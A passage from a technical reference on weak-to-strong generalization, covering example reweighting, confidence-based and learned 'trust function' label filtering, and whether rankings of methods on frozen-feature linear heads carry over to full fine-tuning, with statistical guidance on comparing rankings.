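If a head can classify every training example according to its hard label, the data are linearly separable. Unregularised logistic regression then has no best solution, because scaling up the head's weights always reduces the loss further. As training continues, the examples closest to the decision boundary come to dominate the loss, and the boundary approaches the maximum-margin one, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

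*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why example weights cannot change this endpoint. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. The copies are all at the same point, so the maximum-margin boundary does not move.

An example with two data points shows how the effect fades. A "no" is at −1 on a line and a "yes" is at +1, with a weight of 10 on the "yes". The head computes vx + b, and the loss is e^(−m), where m is how far the logit is on the correct side of zero. Logistic loss is almost the same once m is large. For a given v, the best b is half of ln 10, or 1.15, so the boundary is at −1.15/v. The last column of the table uses a loss of 1/m instead.

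| Head's weight v | Boundary with e^(−m) | Boundary with 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.58 | −0.52 |
| 20 | −0.06 | −0.52 |
| 200 | −0.006 | −0.52 |

With the exponential loss, the weighted boundary drifts back to zero, where it would be without weights, but with the 1/m loss it stays where the weights moved it. Wang and colleagues proposed losses like 1/m, which fall more slowly for well-classified examples. In their neural network experiments, these losses improved test accuracy by up to 9 points over reweighted cross-entropy. However, they used the losses to correct for unequal classes and groups, not for wrong labels.

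The effect of the weights fades slowly. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves an upper bound on the distance between the head's direction and the maximum-margin direction. The bound shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so after a million steps it is half what it was after 1,000. The weights affect a constant in the bound, so they can change how fast the head converges but not the direction it converges to.

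In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) examined whether the same happens in deep networks. They trained convolutional networks on 10,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship. This was still true when they flipped 5% of the labels, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too. An L2 penalty restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

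A light penalty may not be enough for reweighting to change the result. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) analyses regression with very wide networks and with linear models that have more features than examples. In both cases, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution unless a penalty is strong enough to make the fit to the training data clearly worse. A worse fit might be acceptable for weak labels, since a perfect fit would reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

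### A head and a full model on the same 20,000 examples

A head with 4,096 features can fit roughly 8,000 examples whatever their labels. With 20,000 weakly labelled examples, it will usually fail to fit some of the labels, and the example weights help determine which. Xu, Ye and Ruan proved that on the part of the data that a linear classifier cannot separate, these weights determine the solution even when training runs to the end.

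The exception is a supervisor that the head can copy exactly, like the one Burns and colleagues built for SciQ. Its hard labels are linearly separable however many examples there are, so without a penalty, positive example weights would eventually stop making a difference. Reweighting therefore has the least lasting effect where the student can most easily copy the supervisor's mistakes. Soft labels keep the head's weights from growing without limit, but if the head can match every soft label exactly, reweighting still doesn't change the best solution.

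Even when weights work, the right size depends on the ratio of features to examples, which is about 0.2 here. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) derives the weight that gives two unequal classes the same error rate when only the last layer is trained with squared loss. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight is 80/20, or 4, but the paper's formula gives 7 at a ratio of 0.2. The gap may be smaller in practice because many features are redundant. In the paper's image experiments, two or three directions contained 99% of the variation in the features. The result is also limited to class weights with correct labels, but it is a reason to tune the strength of any weighting scheme instead of taking it from large-sample theory.

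A fully trained network can usually fit all 20,000 labels, including the wrong ones. In theory, positive weights then make no difference by the end of training, but language model fine-tuning rarely gets that far. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. BERT is usually trained for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. A two-epoch weak-to-strong run might therefore still depend heavily on the weights.

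*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies this early period in a network that learns its own features. The network was trained on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With the ordinary loss, it began to tell the rare classes apart only around step 183. With a weighted loss, it had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. In a simplified model of the same situation, features for the common classes are learned about √10 times faster than features for the rare ones when the loss is unweighted. Suitable weights make the speeds roughly equal without changing the final solution.

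This suggests that weak-label reweighting and the stopping rule need testing together. Down-weighting doubtful labels may delay when a full model learns them, but training for more epochs can undo the benefit. But when a head on frozen features can't separate the weakly labeled data, the benefit can persist however long training runs.

### Removing labels outright

The theory about vanishing weights applies only to positive weights. If a network trains until it fits every label, a wrong label with a weight of 0.01 still forces it to give the wrong answer on that example. A weight of 0 removes the example, so the maximum-margin boundary can move. Byrd and Lipton found that removing some of the pictures from one class noticeably changed the networks' predictions, whereas weighting the loss did not.

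Filtering also discards correct labels. In the example with a 20% minority class, instead of using a weight of 7, a researcher could drop examples of the larger class until the two classes were equal in size. For one class separation that Stromberg and colleagues simulated, their formulas give an error rate of 5.5% with the weight and 9.1% after dropping examples.

Burns and colleagues filtered the weak labels for language tasks and chess, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. Filtering helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. The supervisors' confidence was usually well calibrated, so poor calibration does not explain the result. Burns and colleagues do not specify whether the students were heads or fully fine-tuned models.

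A rough calculation gives nearly the same cutoff. If errors are random and the features predict the labels only weakly, n labels of accuracy a are worth about n(2a − 1)² correct ones, so 20,000 labels at 60% accuracy are worth about 800. The most confident fifth, 4,000 labels, would be worth more than the full set if more than about 72% of them were correct. At 75% accuracy, the full set is worth about 5,000 correct labels, so keeping only 4,000 would be worse even if all of them were correct. Real supervisors' errors are not random, which could make filtering more or less useful than this estimate.

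Confident labels also tend to belong to easy examples. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models did well on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Researchers should therefore report the accuracy of a student trained on filtered labels by difficulty where possible.

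### Learning when to trust the supervisor

*Trust Functions*, a 2026 paper from Johns Hopkins University whose chess chains appeared earlier, replaces the supervisor's stated confidence with a learned estimate. The procedure is:

1. Have the supervisor answer questions from a dataset with correct labels, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Store the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of each answer.
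3. Train a small network, the trust function, to predict from those activations whether the answer is right.
4. Have the supervisor label the target dataset, score its labels with the trust function and keep the highest-scoring ones.
5. Fine-tune the student on the labels that remain.

The frozen features here come from the supervisor, not the student. The researchers fine-tuned the students with LoRA on multiple-choice questions and chess. For mathematics, they used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and scored the student's own attempts against the kept answers. They never trained only a head on the student's frozen features.

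The table compares several ways of choosing the same number of training examples. "Confident" means the weak labels that the supervisor gave the highest probability, and "correct" means the same number of examples with correct labels.

| Task, supervisor and student | Untrained | Random | Confident | Trusted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
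| Multiple choice, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| AIME maths, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MATH, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |

Trusted labels beat random and confident ones in every row and often did about as well as correct labels. The gain over random selection ranged from 0.6 points on the AIME competition problems to 8.1 on MATH, where training on random weak labels made the student worse. Trusted labels did not always do best elsewhere. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on chess, confident labels gave 36.9% and trusted ones 35.4%.

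Selecting labels by the supervisor's confidence takes fewer resources than the trust function and came close to it in some cases. When the supervisor saw five worked examples before the researchers measured its confidence, training on the confident labels brought the largest Qwen3 student to 86.5% on multiple choice, 0.6 points below the trust function. With OLMo2, the difference was 3 points.

The paper's recovery percentages use the untrained student's score as the baseline, whereas PGR uses the supervisor's. In the first row, random weak labels give a recovery of 87% but a PGR of 97%, because the untrained student was already far better than its supervisor.

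### Correct labels behind the filter

The trust function needs correct labels to train on, but they can come from a different dataset than the target. For multiple choice, the researchers trained it on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and applied it to five other datasets. For AIME, they trained it on easier problems. For chess, they trained it on labelled puzzles from the same collection as the target, and used another 10,000 puzzles to teach the supervisor to produce valid moves.

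The trust function's AUC is the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. In a chess test with the smallest Qwen3 supervisor, the AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The choice of activations mattered as much as the number of labels. Taking them from the last token of the question instead of the last token of the answer lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.74, and averaging them over the answer's tokens lowered it to 0.77.

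The trust function transferred to new datasets only when the type of task stayed the same. When trained on chess and tested on multiple-choice questions, it had an AUC of 0.56. When trained on MMLU, it averaged 0.92 across the five multiple-choice datasets with the Qwen3 supervisor, but that average may be too high. MMLU's large training file includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function had probably been trained on some of the questions it later scored. Its AUC was almost perfect on those two datasets. The results on SciQ (0.85) and SocialIQA (0.76) are a safer guide to its performance on new data.

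Correct target labels also helped to decide how many examples to keep on the multiple-choice and maths tasks, though not which ones. On multiple choice, the number kept was the number the supervisor had answered correctly, up to 2,000. Someone without those labels would need another rule. The researchers suggest checking a small labelled sample and choosing the lowest trust threshold for which

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ target error rate

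where n is the number of checked labels above the threshold and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With 3,000 checked chess labels, a 10% target and δ = 0.1, this kept about 16% of the pool. About 474 checked labels were above the threshold, so the second term was about 0.05 and the observed error rate could be at most about 5%. But the guarantee holds for one threshold fixed in advance. Correcting for a search over 3,000 thresholds raises the second term to about 0.10, and no threshold then met the target.

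### Better labels or better examples?

Filtering changes which inputs the student sees as well as how accurate the labels are. The chess experiments separated these two effects for the largest Qwen3 student. With randomly chosen puzzles, replacing the weak labels with correct ones raised accuracy from 38.1% to 39.9%. With the puzzles that the trust function selected, correct labels gave 43.6%, so the choice of puzzles added 3.7 points even when every label was correct.

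The trust function tended to select easier puzzles, but that does not explain the gain. Training on random puzzles with the same mix of difficulties helped smaller students, but the largest student scored only 35.9%. Keeping the supervisor's moves on the trusted puzzles gave 44.1%, slightly more than replacing them with the official answers. This may be because some moves that the dataset counts as wrong are good alternatives. A chess engine often rated them above the official answer.

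These results show that a filter built on frozen features can help a student trained with LoRA, but not how the filter would rank against other methods if the student were only a head. For EleutherAI's probe filtering, selective weak-to-strong training and the selection methods found by Anthropic's automated researchers, the conclusions also depend on which weights the student trained after the selection.

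A direct test would take little extra work once the student's features are stored. A researcher could train one head on the trusted weak labels, one on a random selection of the same size, one on all the weak labels and one on the trusted examples with correct labels. A fifth head could train on the full set, with each example weighted by its trust score. The researchers mention weighting but tested only filtering, and weighting has the best chance of competing with filtering when the head can't fit every label.

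## Why the order of methods can change when the whole model is trained

Full fine-tuning changes a model's features and can improve them even when the labels are flawed. Burns and colleagues measured this on the language tasks where linear heads trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy and full fine-tuning averaged 82%. They fine-tuned the whole model on weak labels, froze it, and trained a new head on correct labels. This head averaged 78%, which closes 60% of the gap.

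Both heads were linear and learned from correct labels, so the six extra points came from the features. Training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier for a linear classifier to find. The 78% is not a weak-to-strong result, because the new head needed correct labels. The model fine-tuned on weak labels scored noticeably below 78% with its own answers, so its features contained information that those answers did not reflect.

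Some of the improvement may come only from fine-tuning moving information from an earlier layer to the last one. The heads used the last layer's activations, and the layer comparisons described above found that a head often works better on an earlier layer.

Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on weak labels first and then using weak-to-strong methods to train heads on the improved features. That would take one full training run instead of one per method. The heads should probably train on fresh examples, because the model has already fitted the weak labels on the fine-tuning examples.

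### How weak labels can improve features

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves that weak supervision can improve features in a two-layer network. The target is a sum of several tasks, each depending on one direction in the input. Pretraining has given the strong network a separate group of neurons for each task and narrowed down where that task's direction lies, but the neurons for the target task do not yet point in the right direction. The weak model is a small network specialised in that task.

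Training then adjusts only the first layer, the reverse of head-only training. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions, pretraining had narrowed the target direction to a 128-dimensional subspace. A random direction in that subspace typically has an alignment of about 0.09 with the right one, where 1 is perfect. After 10,000 steps of training on the weak model's outputs, the target neurons that started under favourable conditions reached an alignment of about 0.95. The neurons for a second task kept an alignment close to 1.0 with their own direction.

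Ordinary supervised training did worse in the same simulation. The second task's neurons turned towards the target task's direction, reaching an alignment of about 0.8, and lost their own feature. But the supervised inputs came from the whole space, while the weakly supervised inputs came mostly from the target subspace, so the result doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones. The proof doesn't cover training of the second layer, so it explains how a useful feature can appear but not how well a head would use it.

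### What every head has in common

The squared-error account from the start of this reference shows why changing features matter for the order of methods. A head's predictions h always lie within what the frozen features can express. Whatever method trained it,

head's error = ‖h − f_in‖² + ‖f_out‖²

where f_in and f_out are the parts of the correct answers that a head can and cannot express. The second term is the same for every head on those features, so methods can differ only in the first. Under full fine-tuning, each method ends with its own features and therefore its own f_out.

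Suppose the head trained with method A has an error of 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, and the one trained with method B has an error of 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28. If full fine-tuning leaves the first term of each sum unchanged but lowers the second to 0.15 under A and 0.05 under B, the totals become 0.20 for A and 0.13 for B. B now ranks first, even though the head-only measurements were accurate.

### A higher ceiling changes the scores

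Full fine-tuning usually raises the strong ceiling, so the same gain in accuracy gives a lower PGR. If a supervisor scores 60% and a student 63%, the PGR is 3/12, or 25%, when the ceiling is 72%, but 3/22, or about 14%, when the ceiling is 82%. A fall in PGR between a head-only test and a full run may therefore come from the higher ceiling rather than a weaker method.

The ceiling can change the order of methods when researchers average PGR over several tasks, but not on a single task, where all methods share the same ceiling. In the following example, the supervisor scores 60% on both tasks, and the students' scores stay the same while the ceiling rises from 70% to 72% on the first task and from 65% to 80% on the second.

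| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy on task 1 | 66% | 63% |
| Student's accuracy on task 2 | 62% | 64% |
| Average PGR with the lower ceilings | 50% | 55% |
| Average PGR with the higher ceilings | 30% | 22.5% |

Method B looks better with the lower ceilings because each point on task 2 is a fifth of the gap, compared with a twentieth with the higher ceilings. Comparing accuracies task by task avoids this problem.

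A low ceiling can also hide real differences between methods. If the supervisor scores 68% and the ceiling head 72%, all the useful methods will probably score within four points of each other. Two methods that tie on frozen features could be far apart in a full model with a ceiling of 82%.

### Supervisor errors that become easier to copy

In the SciQ experiments described earlier, a student gained little when it could copy its supervisor's errors and much more when it could not. Full fine-tuning can change which errors the student is able to copy. Suppose a supervisor misjudges product reviews that quote another customer, and the student's frozen features contain little information about quotations. For a head trained on those features, the errors are almost random, so a filter that removes such reviews mainly reduces its training data. A fully trained student could learn to detect quotations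 and repeat the mistake, and the same filter might then be the best method.

When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students of different sizes, the larger ones agreed less with their supervisors' errors than the smaller ones did, even without early stopping. More capacity therefore does not always lead to more copying. They suggest that one pretrained model's errors may be hard for another to fit when data are limited. If so, the risk of copying should grow with more data or longer training.

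*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests why the value of extra labels might also change. It analyses students trained to full convergence on fixed random features, with no penalty on the weights. How much of the supervisor's error the student filters out depends on whether labels or features are scarcer. When features are scarcer, more labels help. When labels are scarcer, the student gains only within a limited range of label counts.

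Discarding labels should hurt a head with 4,096 features and 20,000 weak labels, because it has fewer features than labels. If the model instead has seven billion trainable weights, there are far fewer labels than weights, and discarding some labels might help. This extends the theory well beyond fixed features, and the number of weights is a crude measure of what a network can express, but it is a reason not to assume that filtering will rank the same in both kinds of training.

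### Overfitting that does no harm on fixed features

In the linear example used for bootstrapping, pure-noise features let a student fit the weak labels almost perfectly without harming its predictions on new examples. This is called benign overfitting. Xue and colleagues explain it by splitting the features into a few main directions, which many examples share, and a very large number of minor ones. The minor directions are nearly independent between examples, so each example effectively has its own direction, which the head can use to fit that example's label.

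For instance, suppose each example has a million independent noise features whose squares add up to 1. An example's noise vector then has an inner product of 1 with itself, but typically about 0.001 with another example's noise vector. A head can therefore fit a wrong label through one example's noise and hardly change its prediction for another example. The error does harm only if it also lies along a main direction.

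The theorem assumes fixed features. If fine-tuning creates a main feature direction from something the wrongly labelled examples share, fitting their labels starts to affect predictions on new inputs. A method that limits how closely the student fits its labels could then be useless when only a head is trained but valuable when the whole model is trained.

A method can also help a head trained on frozen features but not the full model. In preliminary full fine-tuning experiments, Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay or dropout, and none from LoRA, even after trying several ranks, though they had not tuned these methods as well as possible. They note that their students were already bad at imitating weak labels, which left little imitation for regularisation to prevent. A head that can easily copy its supervisor might benefit from stronger regularisation,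 and a researcher could wrongly expect the same benefit from the full model.

### Losses that reshape the features

Training the whole model with a confidence loss also changes the features. The student's next predictions come from those changed features and become part of its targets.

A network with one trainable layer below the head is enough to show the effect. Let the features be φ(x) = Wx and the logit be v·φ(x), where v is the head. A gradient step of size s on example x changes the features of any other input x′ by

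−s (p − target)(x·x′) v

where p is the student's probability of "yes". In the earlier example, the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the weak label is 0.3. Under plain training, p − target is 0.40, so inputs similar to x shift away from "yes". Under the confidence loss with α = 0.75, it is −0.125, and they shift towards "yes".

When the student's answer is right, the shift can make the correct distinction clearer for a whole group of similar inputs, but when it is wrong, the mistake spreads to the group and becomes part of the features. With a frozen network, φ(x′) does not change in either case. This feedback may be part of why the entropy loss worked well on heads early on but did worse than the main confidence loss under full fine-tuning, though the paper doesn't identify a cause.

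Some methods work only by changing features. One is extra training on the text of the reward-modelling data, which Burns and colleagues found raised PGR by roughly 10% to 20%, even when the ceiling model received the same training. Features stored before this training cannot reflect its benefit, so testing the method with a head means doing the text training first and then recomputing the features.

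### Speed and step size

As explained in the discussion of early stopping, a number of epochs chosen for a head does not carry over to a full model. The order of methods can also change because they learn at different speeds. In the running example, the gradient is 0.40 under plain training but 0.05 under the confidence loss with α = 0.5. A head trained for 200 epochs may have time to converge under both losses, while a two-epoch fine-tuning run may end before the slower method has finished learning. The Adam optimizer largely cancels a slowdown that affects all examples equally, but not one that affects only the examples on which the student and supervisor disagree.

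The head's starting weights also matter. In the formula above, the features move in proportion to v, so if the head starts at zero, the first step does not change them. The non-zero starting weights that Burns and colleagues used, described earlier, let the features change from the first step.

One way to limit that early change is to train the head first and then fine-tune all the layers. When the lower layers start to change, p is then closer to its target and the gradients are smaller. Burns and colleagues tried this technique, called LP-FT, because it is meant to protect pretrained features. It did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning, so their students apparently did not need the original features preserved more carefully.

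### Why the two kinds of training might still agree

The main theoretical argument for similarity is that fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly. If so, the model's output is approximately

output after training ≈ output before training + g(x)·Δθ

where Δθ is the change in all the weights and g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to those weights before training. Since g(x) stays fixed, fine-tuning behaves like fitting a linear head on frozen features, with the gradients as the features. Xue and colleagues cite earlier work on language models that supports this view, and use it to justify studying linear heads.

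But a seven-billion-parameter model has seven billion gradient features per example, and a head-only test stores only the ones that belong to the head, which are the final activations. Because g(x) does not change in this approximation, there is no feedback between a loss and the features. Full fine-tuning can still have a higher ceiling than a head trained on the activations, copy different errors, and learn some directions faster.

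Xue and colleagues also provide the best evidence that frozen features can predict something about full fine-tuning. Their score, mentioned earlier as a way to shortlist intermediate supervisors, starts from a table K of the inner products between the feature vectors of n examples. For each model they compute

P = (K/n)(K/n + βI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of regularisation. Multiplying a list of labels by P gives the model's ridge fit to them. It keeps a share λ/(λ + β) of each direction, the same share as in the table on early stopping.

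Write P_w for the weak model, P_s for the strong one and y for the list of correct labels. The supervisor misses (I − P_w)y, and the student learns the part of this error that its own features can express. Under the paper's assumptions, the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling's is therefore approximately

‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

The score leaves out y and uses the size of the matrix P_s(I − P_w), measured as the most it can stretch any list of labels. A lower score predicts a better student.

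Because the score leaves out the labels, the bound it gives can be well above the actual difference. In the earlier linear example, where the supervisor's feature had a signal share of 0.6, (I − P_w)y is 0.4y plus a noise term that the student cannot express, so the actual difference is 0.4², or 0.16. The score is √0.4, or about 0.63, which guarantees only that the difference is at most 0.40. Such a score can still rank supervisors usefully even when it gives little information about the size of the student's error.

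The table gives details of the three sets of experiments mentioned earlier, in which the researchers varied the supervisor and kept the strong model fixed.

| Trained part | Strong model | Supervisors | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | MolBERT, a model for molecules | 150 small transformers | Three kinds of molecular property |
| Head | NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements |
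| Whole model | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension |

The score tracked the student's error in all three, and it also reflected differences that model size did not. For example, some of the smallest molecular models were better supervisors than models with twice their hidden size, probably because they had trained for longer. Among the smaller supervisors for Qwen-7B, size predicted the student's error poorly, but the score still tracked it.

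For the fully fine-tuned Qwen-7B, however, the researchers used activations from all layers of the pretrained models. The last layer alone predicted the results less well. They attribute this to interactions between layers during fine-tuning. A test that trained only a head on the last layer's activations would have used the less informative features.

The experiments also rank supervisors rather than training methods. Two losses used with the same pair of models get the same score, because neither P_w nor P_s depends on the loss. The formula could represent a purely regularising method through β, but it can't represent a confidence loss. The results are therefore good evidence for using frozen features to choose a supervisor, but only indirect evidence for using them to choose a method.

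### When frozen features are a fair guide

A head-only test is more likely to be informative when the correct answers can already be read linearly from the frozen features. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested how much this matters when all of a model's weights are trained, in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took relations that a model already knew, such as the continent of each place, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on some of the places and checked whether it gave the right words for the others. For example, a model that had learned "crab" for Paris should also give it for Munich.

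Before fine-tuning, they trained linear probes to predict the original answers from the model's activations. Across 70 relations, the correlation between probe accuracy and how well the new relation later generalised was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training subjects.

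Knowing the facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The fine-tuned models' mistakes also resembled those of the probes. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects. Full fine-tuning seems to have built partly on the structure the probes found, although most of the errors had some other explanation.

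The study compared tasks rather than methods, and all its training labels were correct. It therefore supports using a probe to judge whether a task suits a head-only test, but it does not show whether a fully trained model would copy a supervisor's mistakes. Its probes also used whichever layer did best in cross-validation, so a poor result on the final layer alone would not prove a task unsuitable.

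*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* comes closer to the problem because it uses weak labels. It tests 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining, with models of about one billion parameters as supervisors. The task was to pick the more helpful or more harmless of two chatbot replies. Very early versions, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform their supervisor, but later ones did, and the gains eventually levelled off.

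Linear probe accuracy predicted these results better than pretraining loss did. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation between versions. But the reported student accuracies come from a linear head on a frozen network, so both measurements depend on how well a linear classifier can read the answers from the features. This supports checking the features before a head-only test, but it does not show that full fine-tuning would have given the same results.

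The paper's simulations suggest that poor features can be a problem even when training adjusts the student's representation. A student that started with an alignment of 0.1 to the correct direction never beat its supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 or more soon did, although very long training slowly brought them back towards the supervisor's level. If pretraining has barely captured a task, a comparison may only rank methods that all fail.

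The order of methods may change even when the correct answers can be read from the student's frozen features, because the supervisor's errors may be readable too. With a small set of correct labels, a researcher can find the supervisor's mistakes and train a probe to predict them from those features. If the probe succeeds, a head and a full model can both learn the pattern of errors, so a head-only test can at least show which methods resist it. If the probe fails, the full model might still learn the pattern by changing its features, so a good result on the head is only weak evidence that a method will resist the errors in full fine-tuning.

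## Choosing which methods to rerun and designing the rerun

A clear ranking of methods on one dataset in a head-only test is weak evidence about how they will rank under full fine-tuning. Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways, so if the head-only and full fine-tuning rankings were unrelated, they would still match exactly on one dataset about 4% of the time and have the same winner 25% of the time. A researcher who compared them on six datasets would have a 23% chance of finding at least one exact match.

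### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Kendall's τ compares two rankings one pair of methods at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same measure to test whether small language models can show which pretraining data will suit a larger one. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets. Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of pairs of datasets in the same order as models with a billion, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.6.

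If two rankings of four methods are unrelated, τ has a standard deviation of 0.49 on one dataset and 0.28 when averaged over three. An average of 0.6 over three datasets is only about two standard deviations above chance. Even that figure assumes the datasets are independent, but datasets in a weak-to-strong comparison usually share a supervisor and a student.

Researchers should compute τ separately on each dataset, then average the results. Suppose that, with heads, methods A and B score 60% and 61% on a hard dataset and 85% and 86% on an easy one. Under full fine-tuning, they score 70% and 69% on the hard dataset and 92% and 91% on the easy one. The order of the methods reverses on both datasets, but pooling all the scores still gives a Pearson correlation of 0.996, because the same dataset is hard in both kinds of training.

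Spearman's correlation, the other common measure, uses differences in rank and penalises large moves more heavily. Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. With four methods, swapping the top two gives the same τ (0.67) and Spearman correlation (0.8) as swapping the bottom two, but only the swap at the top changes which method a researcher would choose. Regret is therefore worth reporting too. It is the best score under full fine-tuning minus the full fine-tuning score of the method that scored best on heads.

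A measure that works well on average can also fail in close comparisons. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) examined measures meant to predict which image classifiers cope best with corrupted pictures, and found that one with a high average correlation could still misrank models that differed in only one hyperparameter. A head-only test might likewise separate a confidence loss from filtering but fail to show which of two strengths of the confidence loss works better.

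The ranking of methods also varies between fine-tuning runs, which limits how well any low-compute test can predict it. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen-14B, apparently training all its weights, with plain cross-entropy, five other losses and a method of their own. Their method came first in all six combinations of dataset and supervisor, but the order of the six losses varied. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, only 5 of the 15 pairs of losses had the same order on SciQ as on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions (τ = −0.33). On SciQ, the adaptive loss moved from last of the six to first with a stronger supervisor, but its lead was 0.1 points, probably a single test answer.

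### Paired differences, seeds and ties

To measure a method's gain, a researcher subtracts the plain student's accuracy from the method's accuracy on the same split with the same weak labels, then repeats this on several splits. Pairing the scores this way removes the variation that both students share. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 point between splits and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 1.4 if the scores were uncorrelated.

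Full training runs need repeats too. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points between runs of their largest models that differed only in the random seed. With a standard deviation of 2 points and three runs per method, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of 1.6 points, so a one-point lead would be weak evidence that one method is better. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model may well vary less, but a researcher has to measure this.

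A simple rule is to treat two methods as tied if their difference is less than twice its standard error, and to leave tied pairs out of τ. Otherwise, pairs ordered largely by chance count for or against the frozen-feature test.

Counting wins across datasets can mislead because it ignores the size of each difference. When EleutherAI trained students with LoRA, the confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. A test that counts only wins would give a one-sided p-value of 0.013. But a paired t-test, which uses the size of each difference, gave 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size, gave 0.079. The Wilcoxon result implies that the differences on the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse had an average size rank of about 15, where 21 is the largest. The confidence loss seems to have helped on most datasets by small amounts and hurt on a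 few by larger amounts.

EleutherAI used AUC, the measure introduced earlier with the trust function. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so making them all more extreme does not raise it. The average probability of the correct answer would be an unfair score here because a confidence loss changes the probabilities directly, even though in *DataDecide* that score often predicted the larger models' ranking better than accuracy did.

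### Tuning without correct labels

Every method has settings to choose, and a real application may have no correct labels to choose them with. The simplest solution is to fix the settings in advance, as Lang and colleagues did by using the defaults in OpenAI's published code. Using defaults favours methods whose defaults happen to suit the new models.

Using identical settings for every method can also bias the comparison. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 on a web-text dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. A slightly higher learning rate reversed which dataset gave the better model. They fixed this by training the small models at a very low learning rate, which raised the Spearman correlation between the small models' results and those of carefully tuned larger models above 0.95 across 23 datasets.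 This would probably work badly for weak-to-strong methods, because a student that learns so slowly might never start copying the supervisor's errors, which is what the methods are supposed to prevent.

Another option is to tune on tasks that have correct labels and apply the settings unchanged to the target task. With three datasets, a researcher can tune on two and score on the third, rotating which one is held out. This favours methods whose best settings vary little between tasks, but that stability is partly a real advantage, since anyone using the method without correct labels would depend on it.

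Tuning on agreement with held-out weak labels needs no other task, but it rewards copying the weak supervisor, just as it does in early stopping. The confidence loss lowers agreement with the supervisor, so tuning this way could push the loss's strength α towards zero and reduce the method to plain training. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the loss makes no difference.

The theory in favour of noisy validation labels assumes simpler errors. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that a perfect classifier has the highest agreement with noisy labels if the errors depend only on the true class and each class keeps its correct label more often than it gets any one wrong label. Real candidates are rarely perfect. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, proved that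 choosing by agreement is guaranteed to find the most accurate of any set of candidates only if the errors are uniformly random. In a yes-or-no task with such errors,

agreement = (1 − w) + (2w − 1) × student's accuracy

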